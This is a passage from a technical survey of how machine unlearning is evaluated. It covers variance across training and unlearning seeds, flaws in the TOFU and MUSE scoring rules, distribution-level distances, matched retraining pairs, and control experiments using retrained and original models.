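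In these experiments, forget accuracy is the share of test images from the forgotten class that a model labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the other classes. Neither measure uses the deleted photographs, so the results show how consistently a method removes a class, but not whether the model still contains information about particular photographs.

### Variation from training and from unlearning

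Suppose an evaluator trains I original models and runs an unlearning method J times from each. The score of run j from original model i is then

score = m + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ,

where m is the overall average, aᵢ is the shift due to training seed i, and bᵢⱼ is the further shift due to the unlearning seed. Let σ²(train) be the variance of the first shift and σ²(unlearn) the average variance of the second. A single score has variance σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn).

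The J runs from one original model all share the same aᵢ. Averaging them divides the unlearning variance by J but leaves the shift from training untouched. The I original models are independent of one another, so averaging over them divides everything by I. The variance of the overall average is therefore

(σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn)/J) / I.

With one original model, this variance cannot fall below σ²(train), no matter how many unlearning runs the evaluator adds. Lanyon and colleagues list earlier papers that used a single original model and three, five or ten unlearning runs.

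Two of the methods they tested show how much the split can vary. SSD, the weight-weakening method from the kernel tests, makes no random choices, so it always returns the same model from the same original. Random Labels gives the forget images random wrong labels and trains on them together with the retain set, so its result also depends on the unlearning seed. When the task was to remove a narrow class, the variance of SSD's forget accuracy averaged 295 squared percentage points over the five forget classes, all of it from training. For Random Labels, 7.2 came from training and 43.4 from unlearning. With these numbers, the formula gives the following standard deviations for the average forget accuracy, in percentage points.

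| Original models | Unlearning runs from each | SSD | Random Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | 17.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

An evaluator who ran SSD ten times from one original model would get ten identical scores and might report a standard deviation of zero, even though another original model could easily have given a score 17 points higher or lower. For Random Labels, ten unlearning runs from one original model halve the uncertainty, but one run from each of ten original models reduces it more than even unlimited runs from a single original would. Extra original models take more compute than extra unlearning runs, and Lanyon and colleagues give formulas for balancing the number of each.

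The figure of 17 points probably exaggerates how unstable SSD is in ordinary use. SSD measures a weight's importance by squaring each example's gradient and averaging the squares. Lanyon and colleagues found that the published code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, the correct calculation gives an importance of 1, but the published code gives 0 when they are in the same batch. The result therefore depended on how the program shuffled examples into batches, which made a method that should have been deterministic slightly random.

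They corrected the code but kept the old settings, which may not suit the corrected version. With the published code, training still accounted for most of the variance in forget accuracy on the same tasks (6.2, versus 0.7 from unlearning), but the standard deviation was under 3 points. The correction also made retain accuracy much more stable on these tasks, so the two versions seem to fail in different places.

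The training seed was usually, but not always, the main source of variation. When Random Labels removed a whole class, its forget accuracy hardly varied, and most of the variation in its retain accuracy came from unlearning, though the total variance was only about 0.2. UNSIR, which learns noise patterns to damage the model's knowledge of a class and then repairs the rest, was more typical. Its forget accuracy on whole classes had a variance of 38.6 from training and 22.9 from unlearning.

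Lanyon and colleagues also tried two other kinds of model, including a simple program for ranking search results that ten simulated clients trained together. Its results varied much more across ten training seeds with one unlearning run each than across ten unlearning runs from a single training seed. This was true for all three kinds of user behaviour they simulated.

The other was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on facts about invented authors. Across five training seeds, the scores for gradient ascent covered nearly the whole possible range. This is weaker evidence because they ran unlearning only once from each model, so the effect of training cannot be separated from that of unlearning. One of the two scores was also a p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's. These p-values would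 spread evenly between 0 and 1 even if unlearning were perfect, so only the spread in the other score, which measures general ability, is a sign of instability.

### Retrained models have steadier averages

Lanyon and colleagues reported that the average accuracy of retrained models usually varied less from seed to seed than that of unlearned models. This helps evaluators who can retrain only a few models, and it suggests that those who compare average accuracies should often use extra computation for original models instead.

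A likely reason is that ordinary training keeps correcting the model's errors until accuracy levels off, so different runs end up with similar overall accuracy. Many unlearning methods make a fixed change without this correction. SSD, for example, weakens a weight only if it is sufficiently more important to the forget set than to the retain set. Small differences between two original models can put many weights over that threshold in one model but not the other.

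Part of the result also follows from the choice of tasks. Ten of the forget sets are whole classes, and on these, retrained models have a forget accuracy of zero with every seed. The other five forget sets and retain accuracy are more informative, but retain accuracy is an average over thousands of test images, which can hide a lot of variation between models.

Suppose retrained classifiers always label 8,900 of 10,000 test images correctly, always get 100 wrong, and get each of the other 1,000 right half the time, independently. Their average accuracy is 94%, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points. Yet for any two of these classifiers, one will be right and the other wrong on about 500 images. An evaluator could estimate average accuracy very well from one retrained model, but that model's result on any of the 1,000 uncertain images would predict another's no better than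 chance. Real errors tend to occur together, which would make accuracy vary more between models than in this example.

### Individual predictions vary much more

The batch-order experiment by Hayes and colleagues shows how much results for a single photograph can vary. U-LiRA missed an unlearned photograph in ten of 100 models, and in ten more it was nearly undecided, with a membership probability between 50% and 60%. The researchers also trained 100 models without the photograph, and U-LiRA wrongly flagged it as forgotten in some of them. A single retrained model can therefore give the wrong impression of how retraining affects results for a photograph, even if the test is right about most retrained models.

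In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers, using the same ten training seeds for the original and retrained models. The forget set was a fixed random tenth of the training images. On CIFAR-100, they used a simple population test to separate forgotten images from test images by their loss. For the retrained ResNet-18 models, the test was right 49% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing.

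But the test assigned 10% of the forgotten images to the forget set in all ten retrained models. If each result were an independent coin toss, this would happen to only 0.1% of the images. None of these models had trained on the forget set, so memorization cannot explain the agreement. Some photographs are probably easy for any classifier trained on this kind of data, and their low loss makes them look like training images every time. The result from a single retrained model would be fairly reliable for these photographs but not for many others, and only repeated training can identify which photographs give consistent results.

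Cadet and colleagues also found that an unlearning method's results could change with the training seed, even with the same data split and method settings, so they recommend testing methods on several original models. They ran each method once per original model, so their results, like those from the language model above, don't separate variation due to training from variation due to unlearning.

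### Redrawing a language-model reference

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much a reference model changes when it is rebuilt. They took small language models from five families, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each further on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They trained the reference from the same pretrained model on the same text, leaving out the four facts to forget. For one model in each family, they rebuilt the reference three times and measured the probability each version assigned to new wordings of the facts.

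The differences are in log probability, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). In the middle family of the five, one in ten gaps between retrained references exceeded 0.93 nats. At that gap, one reference gives a wording about 2.5 times the probability that another gives it. The corresponding figure ranged from 0.82 nats in the most consistent family to 2.92 nats, a factor of nearly 19, in the least consistent.

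An evaluator with one reference might see an unlearned model differ from it by 0.8 nats on some fact and conclude that unlearning had failed, even though a second retrained model might have differed from that reference by as much. Yang and Yeung attribute the variation to training in bf16, a 16-bit number format, which doesn't give exactly the same result each time. They acknowledge that the percentiles are uncertain because they come from three redraws. The range is still wide enough to show that one tolerance won't suit every model family, and they set a separate tolerance for each when they audit their own evaluation criteria.

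### Distances between weights

Retrained models differ even more in their weights than in their predictions. In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) removed the five tree classes from CIFAR-100 and retrained a ResNet-50 three times with different data orders. They took one retrained model as the reference and measured how far the others were from it, relative to how far the reference had moved from its starting weights.

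When training started from a pretrained network, the distance was 72% to 73% of that movement for the other two retrained models and 75% for the original model, which had trained on every tree. When the researchers trained from scratch, they measured from zero instead of from the random starting weights. The other retrained models were then at 154% to 167%, and the original was within that range at 158%. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size would be at about 141%, because perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart. By this measure, retraining from scratch gives a network almost unrelated to the previous one.

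Hayes and colleagues point out one reason retrained models can have very different weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's outputs exactly the same but can move its weights far from where they were. Retrained models would therefore probably fail a weight comparison with one another, so it is not surprising that Cadet and colleagues found no unlearning method whose weights came consistently close to those of retrained models.

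### Choosing between two methods with a noisy reference

Even when forget accuracy is fairly steady across retrained models, it can vary enough to reverse a ranking of unlearning methods. Suppose the forget accuracy of retrained models follows a bell curve with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 1 point. Unlearning method A always gives 85% and method B always gives 86%, so A is closer to the typical retrained model, but B is closer to any retrained model that scores above 85.5%.

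An evaluator with only one retrained model will rank B closer whenever that model scores above 85.5%, the halfway point between the two methods. The halfway point is half a standard deviation above the mean, so this happens with probability 31%. If the evaluator averages the scores of ten retrained models, the standard deviation of that average is 1/√10, or about 0.32 points. The halfway point is then 1.58 standard deviations above the true mean, and the probability of ranking B closer falls to about 6%.

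These figures assume that the scores of A and B don't vary, which the experiments above contradict. Suppose each method's score also has a standard deviation of 1 point around its average, and the evaluator runs each method once. The evaluator then ranks B closer 42% of the time with one retrained model and 37% of the time with the mean of ten. Most of the remaining noise comes from the unlearned models, so adding more retrained models hardly helps. If the evaluator also averages ten runs of each method, each from a separate original model, the probability falls to 11%.

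### When exact unlearning gets a worse score

Averaging solves only part of the problem, because a distance to a random reference can rank methods wrongly even with unlimited data. Let U be the score of an unlearned model and R the score of an independently retrained one, and write E for the average over many runs. The average squared distance between them is

E(U − R)² = (mean of U − mean of R)² + variance of U + variance of R.

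If unlearning is exact, the means are equal and both variances are σ², so the average squared distance is 2σ². A method that always returns a model with the mean score of retrained models has zero variance, so its average squared distance is only σ². This is a better result than exact unlearning gets, although the method doesn't reproduce the variation of retraining and therefore fails the definition of exact unlearning. A method that fine-tunes every model towards the same target outputs could come close to this case.

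In the example with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 1 point, exact unlearning scores 2 and a method fixed at 85% scores 1. A method fixed at 85.9% scores 0.81 + 1 = 1.81, so it also beats exact unlearning, even though its accuracy is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.

The fixed method's advantage grows when the reference is the mean of many retrained models. With ten models, the expected squared distance is σ² + σ²/10 for exact unlearning and σ²/10 for the fixed method, so the advantage rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 11. The fixed method also does better when plain distances replace squared ones. For normal distributions, the average distance from one random reference is 1.13σ for exact unlearning and 0.80σ for the method fixed at the mean.

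The trouble is that two models can be far apart merely because each group varies. The energy distance corrects for this by subtracting the average distance within each group:

energy distance = 2·E|U − R| − E|U − U′| − E|R − R′|.

Here U′ is the score of a second unlearned model and R′ is the score of a second retrained model, each independent of the first. The energy distance is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

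With σ = 1, exact unlearning has an energy distance of 2 × 1.13 − 1.13 − 1.13 = 0. The method fixed at 85% has no variation, so its energy distance is 2 × 0.80 − 0 − 1.13, or about 0.47. A method fixed at 86% has an energy distance of about 1.20. The order is now correct, with exact unlearning first and the method that matches neither the mean nor the variation last.

The formula has to use unsquared distances, because with squared ones the variances would cancel and leave only twice the squared difference between the means. The method fixed at 85% would then score zero, as if it were exact.

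The squared MMD described in the previous section is similar but uses similarities between models instead of distances. Both measures can be applied to lists of outputs, such as predictions on many photographs. Both need at least two retrained models and two unlearned ones, because they compare models within each group.

### Matched pairs

Some evaluators try to remove the noise instead of measuring it, by giving the original and retrained models the same initial weights and, as far as possible, the same data in the same order. Cadet and colleagues used the same initialisation seeds for both models, and Yang and Yeung also reused the same training text without the forget facts.

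Reusing a seed doesn't by itself preserve the order of the data. A program that shuffles 49,900 photographs will generally put them in a completely different order from one that shuffles 50,000 with the same seed. To keep the order, the evaluator has to save the original sequence and delete the 100 forgotten photographs from it. The program then has to handle the gaps, and each way of doing so changes the training differently.

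Suppose each batch holds 100 photographs, so one pass through the original data takes 500 steps. If the program closes the gaps, every photograph after a gap moves forward. Halfway through the pass, about 50 forgotten photographs are gone, so about half of each batch comes from what was the next batch in the original run. By the end, the shift is a whole batch, and the pass takes 499 steps instead of 500. If the learning rate falls after a set number of steps, it now falls at a slightly different point in the data.

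If the program leaves the deleted photographs' places empty, about 82% of the batches in each pass stay the same, and nearly all the others are one or two photographs short. Each remaining photograph in a short batch then counts for slightly more. Filling the gaps with other retained photographs keeps the batches full but shows the model those photographs more often. If the program draws random flips and crops in sequence, deleting one photograph also changes the flips and crops of all the photographs after it, unless the evaluator ties them to particular photographs.

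None of these options keeps the two runs identical for long. Even with the gaps left open, the first batch with missing examples usually comes within the first ten steps. After that the weights differ, so even an identical batch changes the two models differently. Hardware and low-precision arithmetic add further differences, as seen in the rebuilt language models.

How much noise pairing removes depends on how similar the two runs remain. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much deleting the photographs lowers forget accuracy, and both groups of models have a standard deviation of σ. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of paired models, the difference within a pair has variance

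2σ²(1 − ρ).

If each run's score has a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point and the runs are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. If ρ is 0.8, that falls to 0.63 points, and the evaluator needs only a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. Pairing makes the estimate more precise without changing the average difference.

For networks trained from scratch, ρ may be close to zero. Summers and Dinneen found that a tiny change to one weight produced nearly the full variation between runs, and deleting 100 photographs is a much larger change.

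Pairing probably helps more when both runs are short and start from the same pretrained network. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the weight changes of two retrained models had a cosine similarity of about 0.69 when both started from the same pretrained network and 0.005 when they trained from scratch. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Similar weight changes don't guarantee similar scores, but an evaluator can estimate ρ directly from a few pairs.

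A single pair shows how one particular model would have turned out if training had skipped these photographs and everything else had stayed the same. This can help a developer who wants to know how the photographs affected a model already in use. But the result depends on how the program handled the gaps left by the removed photographs. It is also only one draw from the reference distribution, so it cannot show whether, or how often, other seeds would have made the retrained model more confident about a photograph.

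Many pairs with different seeds sample the reference distribution, as long as the retrained models follow the original recipe. A program that leaves batches short changes the recipe slightly, so the evaluator should report the change. The shuffling test from the previous section assumes that all the models are independent, so evaluators who use it should give the unlearned and retrained models separate seeds.

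Even exact unlearning doesn't have to reproduce any particular retrained model, so failing to match one is not evidence against an unlearning method. For example, retraining from scratch with a new seed for every request is exact unlearning, but it would fail such a comparison every time.

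## Comparisons that use one retrained model or none

Most language-model benchmarks that use retraining compare every unlearning method with a single retrained model for each forget set. Other evaluators use no retrained model, usually because they lack the computation or the original training data.

### How TOFU scores forgetting

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built from facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. No language model could have been trained on these facts before. The original and retrained models are fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

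For each forgotten question, the evaluator computes a truth ratio from a paraphrase of the correct answer and five similar but wrong answers:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/length).

The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token (a word or part of one), so long and short answers are comparable. The formula uses a paraphrase because training may have raised the probability of the exact original wording. If a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no information about the author might assign 0.4 to both, for a ratio of 1.

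This produces one list of ratios from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their cumulative distributions, which give the share of questions with a ratio at or below each value. If 50% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.8 but only 35% of the retrained model's are, the gap at 0.8 is 0.15. The test statistic is the largest such gap. Maini and colleagues measure forget quality by the test's p-value and treat a high value as strong forgetting. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still uses this measure and describes it as showing whether the two models are statistically indistinguishable on the forget set.

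### Many questions but only two models

With n questions on each side, the test rejects at the 5% level when the largest gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). For 400 questions on each side, this threshold is about 0.096.

The calculation treats questions as the repeated observations, but it compares only one unlearned model and one retrained model. A rejection is therefore evidence that these two models differ on questions of this kind. It is not evidence that the unlearning method differs from retraining, because a second retrained model might also have differed from the first. That conclusion requires repeated runs of unlearning and retraining, with the model as the unit of replication.

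Suppose the logarithms of the truth ratios follow a bell curve across questions, and a new training seed shifts the whole curve. A shift of 0.24 standard deviations opens a gap of 0.096. A seed with that effect could easily make a second retrained model fail the test, and exact unlearning would fail just as often. More questions lower the threshold, to 0.03 with 4,000 on each side, so the test would reject for even smaller differences between seeds.

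How often this happens depends on how much changing the random seed shifts the results on all questions in the same direction, since increases on some questions and decreases on others partly cancel. The retrained language models in the previous section differed noticeably in the probabilities they gave to individual wordings, but that doesn't show how far a whole distribution would shift.

Maini and colleagues avoided comparing raw probabilities partly because two retrained models with different seeds might disagree on them. The truth ratio should be steadier, since anything that raises the probability of every answer equally cancels out. As a check, they fine-tuned two different models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the same retain set and got a p-value of 0.90. But they ran this check on retained questions, whose answers both models had learned. A retrained model hasn't learned the answers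 to the forgotten questions, so its output on them may depend more on the seed.

The p-value is not quite right even as a comparison of two particular models. The test assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, which makes the two lists more alike and causes the test to reject too rarely. But the 400 questions concern only 20 authors, and a model's guesses about one author are probably related, which can make the test reject too often.

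A high p-value doesn't establish a match either. A gap of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.77 with 40 questions and 0.0002 with 400, so the same mismatch can look like excellent forgetting or a clear failure. The test also doesn't match the ratios by question. If the retrained model has a ratio of 0.5 on the first 200 questions and 2 on the rest, and the unlearned model has the reverse, the p-value is 1 even though the two models' ratios differ on every question.

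Like the test, error bars from resampling the questions do not measure variation between training runs. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports unlearning runs from one training seed, so it does not present resampled evaluations as variation between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning outside unlearning, the variation between training runs was about twice the error usually quoted.

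### The privacy score in MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, compare unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters that have to forget either news articles or the Harry Potter books. One of their six criteria is privacy leakage. A membership test called Min-K% Prob scores each text by its least likely tokens, which tend to surprise a model less if it trained on the text. The evaluator computes the AUC for separating forgotten texts from held-out ones, and compares it with the retrained model's:

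privacy leakage = 100% × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model.

Here an AUC near 0 also means near-perfect separation, because the original model assigns higher probability to nearly every forgotten article than to the held-out ones. The original model's leakage score on the news articles is −99.8%. A large positive score means that unlearning has made the model assign unusually low probability to the forgotten texts. Dividing by the retrained model's AUC adjusts for differences between the two groups of texts that are unrelated to training.

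Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and 5%. The retrained news model has an AUC of 0.47, so an unlearned model needs an AUC between about 0.447 and 0.494 to pass. A model at chance, with an AUC of 0.5, would score 6.4% and fail. Gradient ascent narrowly failed, with a score of 5.2%. If another seed had given a retrained model with an AUC of 0.50, the same unlearned model would have scored about −1% and passed.

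The choice of texts adds more noise. With 100 texts in each group, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the tolerance on either side. Some of this error cancels when both models are tested on the same texts. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that this membership test can be sensitive to the evaluation split and vary a lot between random samples.

The two criteria for remembering text and facts count lower scores as better, regardless of how close they are to the retrained model's. On questions about the forgotten news, the retrained model scored 33.1 for overlap with the correct answers. Gradient ascent scored 0, and a version that also trained on the retain set scored 31.0. The benchmark therefore ranks gradient ascent higher, although the other version is much closer to retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, criticise this practice and note that several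 later papers use TOFU without its retrained model, so that a failure to reproduce the answer counts as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would score well by that measure.

### The case for a single reference

The usual justification for using one retrained model or none is the compute that retraining requires. Maini and colleagues ruled out the unlearning competition's method for language models because training the more than 500 models it needed would take too much compute. For pretraining, even one retrained model may be infeasible. Fine-tuning takes much less compute. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU in roughly ten minutes, so ten retrained models would take under two hours and 500 about three and a half days. Larger models take longer, but compute is a weak reason for stopping at one retrained model on a benchmark of this size.

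When retraining the full model is not possible, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating what it leaves out. Substitutes include repeating only the fine-tuning stage, retraining a smaller model, or using a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training.

A stronger argument is that many unlearning methods score so far from the retrained model that seed noise hardly matters. On MUSE's news articles, six of the eight methods had leakage scores above 95% or below −95%. No plausible change in the retrained model's AUC would bring those scores between −5% and 5%.

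Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, asked for the profession of an invented author's father and took the ten answers to which the first of three retrained models gave the highest probability. The negative log-probabilities of these answers (lower means more likely) ranged from 0.9 to 10.6 across the three retrained models and from 13.8 to 2,112 across five unlearned models. Comparison with any one of the retrained models would have exposed all five failures. The example covers one question, with answers chosen to suit one of the models, but the gap is very large.

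The argument for using one retrained model weakens as unlearning methods improve. *GROM* (2026) reports a leakage score of −3.80 on the news articles for its own method and scores above 100 for two older ones. One retrained model is enough to show that the new method comes much closer to retraining. But the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so a score of −3.80 is an AUC difference of only 0.018, and an evaluator would need more retrained models to know whether they normally vary by that much.

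The result of the comparison also depends on the forget set. Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, found that when the forget set was chosen at random, the unlearned model was nearly always similar to the original model. When they removed especially influential examples, the unlearned models clearly differed from the retrained ones.

A single retrained model might also be enough to rank methods, even if their distances from it are uncertain. Lanyon and colleagues found that retrained models have fairly steady average accuracies, which supports this for averages and for methods that are far apart. Ranking the same unlearned models against several retrained ones would test this directly. TOFU and MUSE scores use only one retrained model per task, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking would change with a different one.

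### Scores tied to particular answers

Cho and colleagues object mainly to TOFU's use of paraphrased answers. They applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to remove the 40-question forget set. Forget quality, which they report as the logarithm of the p-value (0 is best), improved from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards. When they replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones, it was −31.05. In their examples, the unlearned model still reproduced the original answers word for word.

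The score of −5.03 would still fail the usual 5% threshold, so the model did not pass the test, but the apparent improvement was misleading because the model recites the answers. That contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures, which need caution because the paper gives base-10 logarithms and an exact test with 40 questions on each side cannot go below about −22.7.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar case. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap between the model's responses and that answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the responses still contained private details.

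Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which lets the models supply the answers. For each question, the evaluator samples 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, then computes how much more likely each answer is under the model that produced it. FADE adds the two averages:

FADE = D(retrained‖unlearned) + D(unlearned‖retrained),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in KLoM. Including both directions catches answers that only the unlearned model would give, which KLoM can largely miss. To find out how low the score can realistically go, they also compute it between retrained models with three different seeds.

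None of the five methods came near that baseline on TOFU. With gradient ascent, the model moved further from the retrained models as unlearning continued, often because it had begun repeating a single word. Results were similar for image generators. For a generator that had to forget Van Gogh's style, FADE was 1.92 between two retrained models and 108.2 between the original and a retrained one. After unlearning with four different methods, it was between 149 and 328. Two of these methods got near-perfect scores from a classifier that checks whether the style has disappeared, but their images had hardly any style, while images from retrained generators had a consistent but wrong style.

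FADE is a better measure of whether a model's outputs match those of the retrained model than of how much the model remembers. A larger FADE doesn't mean that more of the forget set remains, because a model that outputs gibberish can be much further from the retrained model than the original model is, while containing less usable information about the authors. FADE also depends on the chosen questions, and its image version uses approximate likelihoods.

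### Doubts about the retrained model itself

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* covers 234 unlearned models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It does not treat its retrained model as an oracle because the retain set may contain information related to the forget set, the retrained model reflects one fine-tuning recipe, and other models trained only on the retain set may be equally valid.

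Repeated retraining helps with the third problem but doesn't settle which recipe to use. The first problem matters only for some purposes. Yoon and colleagues argue that a correctly unlearned model should still know a fact that also appears in the retained data. Removing the fact itself is a different goal from unlearning in this sense.

Sometimes the overlap is an error in the experiment. MMBench, one of the two datasets in the multimodal study, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. A random split leaves about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well, so the retrained model is still trained on them. The study removed this overlap before comparing methods.

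Even with a clean split, the result depended on whether the researchers compared accuracies or internal activations. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained questions, 78% were closer to the retrained model in accuracy than the original model was, but 94% were further from it in their activations. Two retrained models may also differ a good deal in their activations. Strong updates that ruined accuracy on the retained questions reversed the ranking of methods by accuracy on the forget set.

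### Testing without retraining

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test for an auditor who has the unlearned model but cannot retrain. The auditor needs some images known to be in the retain set and some that the model never saw. The test then works as follows:

1. Take a sample of forgotten images, typically 1,000, and record the network's activations on each.
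2. Split the sample into two halves and compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between them. HSIC pairs the images by position and measures whether images that are similar in one half have partners that are similar in the other.
3. Shuffle the second half 200 times and recompute HSIC each time, which gives a distribution of values.
4. Do the same for the known retained images and the known unseen ones.
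5. Classify the forgotten sample as unseen if its distribution is closer to that of the unseen images.

Zhang and colleagues reason that images used together in training leave a shared trace in the weights, so the network's activations on those images depend on one another. Their mathematical argument is only a heuristic, because the independence assumption they use to remove the unwanted terms would also remove the term they keep.

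Another possible explanation is that the test detects how widely the activations spread. Shuffling breaks any link between particular images in the two halves. With the test's similarity function, the average HSIC over all shuffles is close to (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)/n, where s₁ and s₂ are the average similarities within each half and n is the number of images in a half. With 500 images per half, this is about 0.00032 if both similarities are 0.6 and 0.00050 if both are 0.5. Training could affect the spread by separating the classes more cleanly for images the network has learned.

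The test can still work as a classifier whatever the explanation, and Zhang and colleagues tried it on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. Its performance depended heavily on the setting. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the F1 score, which balances missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was at least 0.97 throughout. For a simpler network on CIFAR-10, it fell to 0.45 in one setting with samples of 400 images. Results were also worse early in training, and a poor choice of known images could make the test unusable.

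They then removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 and drew 100 samples of 1,000 forgotten images. The ranges in the last column cover two layers of the network.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Membership attack success | Samples judged unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3 | 0.30 | 87–94 |
| Random labels | 98.6 | 0.29 | 83–84 |
| SalUn | 98.5 | 0.29 | 52 |
| Sparsity | 90.6 | 0.42 | 51–54 |
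| Unroll | 99.2 | 0.30 | 3–4 |

The test agrees with retraining about Unroll, which left forget accuracy about 6 points too high. The membership attack alone would have missed this failure. The test and retraining disagree about random labels. The test classifies nearly as many samples as unseen as it does for the retrained model, yet forget accuracy is still more than 5 points above the retrained level. Training on wrong labels may have changed the activations without removing everything the network had learned about the images. For Sparsity, the test could barely separate known retained images from known unseen ones, so its result is weak evidence.

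An auditor could use such a test to catch a developer who had hardly changed the model, provided the test first works on images whose status is known. The test cannot show that the unlearned model matches retraining, because a sample passes if it looks more like unseen images than retained ones. It also cannot identify which people remain exposed, because each result covers hundreds of images. Zhang and colleagues treat a higher share of samples classed as unseen as better, but the retrained models reached only 87% to 94%, and an auditor would have to retrain to find that target.

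## Control experiments that put the retrained model through the same test

A test for unlearning can be wrong, and evaluators can check it by running it on a retrained model. They know that this model never used the forget set, so a valid test has to pass it. A test that fails the classifier retrained on the other 49,900 photographs would also fail a developer who had deleted the 100 photographs correctly. The retrained model is what laboratories call a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result whenever the procedure works.

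The original model, which was trained on the forget set and has unlearned nothing, is the opposite control and should fail the test. Evaluators need both controls because the retrained model would also pass a test that every model passes.

A retrained model can fail the test because the evaluator compared the forgotten examples with unsuitable ones, or because the pass mark is too strict for even a retrained model to meet. An original model can pass because the measurement isn't sensitive enough to detect the deletion, or because the forget set barely changed the model, as on MNIST.

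### The wrong comparison group

Membership tests usually compare forgotten examples with unseen ones and treat an AUC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. This assumes that a model trained on neither group would treat them alike. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this assumption on two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two text collections, ArxivMIA and BookMIA. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 texts, then started again from the same base model and left out 200 of those texts.

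Their membership score is a text's loss after fine-tuning divided by its loss under the base model. They compute the AUC of this score between the 200 forgotten texts and 300 texts never used for fine-tuning. They accept a comparison group only if the retrained models' AUC, averaged over three seeds, is between 0.45 and 0.55.

On ArxivMIA, the retrained models averaged 0.474 with Llama and 0.473 with Qwen, close enough to 0.5 for the comparison to be acceptable. On BookMIA, they averaged 0.122 and 0.257. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the test could easily distinguish the groups, even though the fine-tuning had used neither.

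The problem came from BookMIA's labels, which mark whether a text was likely to have been in a base model's pretraining data. Gulati and Wunder took the forget and retain sets from the likely texts and the comparison group from the unlikely ones, so the comparison group came from different books. Fine-tuning on 800 retained excerpts probably helps a model more with other excerpts from the same source than with excerpts from elsewhere. The AUC was about 0.46 before fine-tuning, so checking only the base model would not have revealed the problem.

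They then replaced the comparison group with 300 unused texts from the same source as the forget set. With the models unchanged, the retrained Qwen models' AUC on BookMIA rose from 0.257 to 0.523. This is good evidence that the original comparison group didn't match the forget set in that case, but they chose the replacement after seeing the failure and tried it on only one of the two BookMIA models. The collections also differ in text length, so the comparison group may not explain the whole difference between them.

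Without the control, an evaluator using BookMIA could wrongly conclude that a correctly retrained model still remembers the 200 texts. They could also praise an unlearning method for raising the AUC to 0.5, even though retraining produces a very different AUC.

Yang and Yeung ran into a similar problem on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Their screening test compares a model's loss on forgotten facts with its loss on facts it never learned. The retrained model's loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers and about 8 on the never-learned ones. The forgotten answers are easier to guess because they resemble the retained authors' answers in style. The test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three seeds, but even perfect unlearning would not have brought their loss on the forgotten answers near 8.

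### The swap test

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, remove the effect of a mismatched comparison group by running the test twice with two groups, which must be the same size. In the first run, the developer trains on the retain set and group 1, then unlearns group 1, and group 2 serves as the unseen examples. In the second run, the groups swap roles. For each run, the evaluator computes the attacker's advantage, which is the share of forgotten examples that the attacker labels "forgotten" minus the share of unseen examples that it labels "forgotten". The final score is 1 minus the absolute value of the average advantage.

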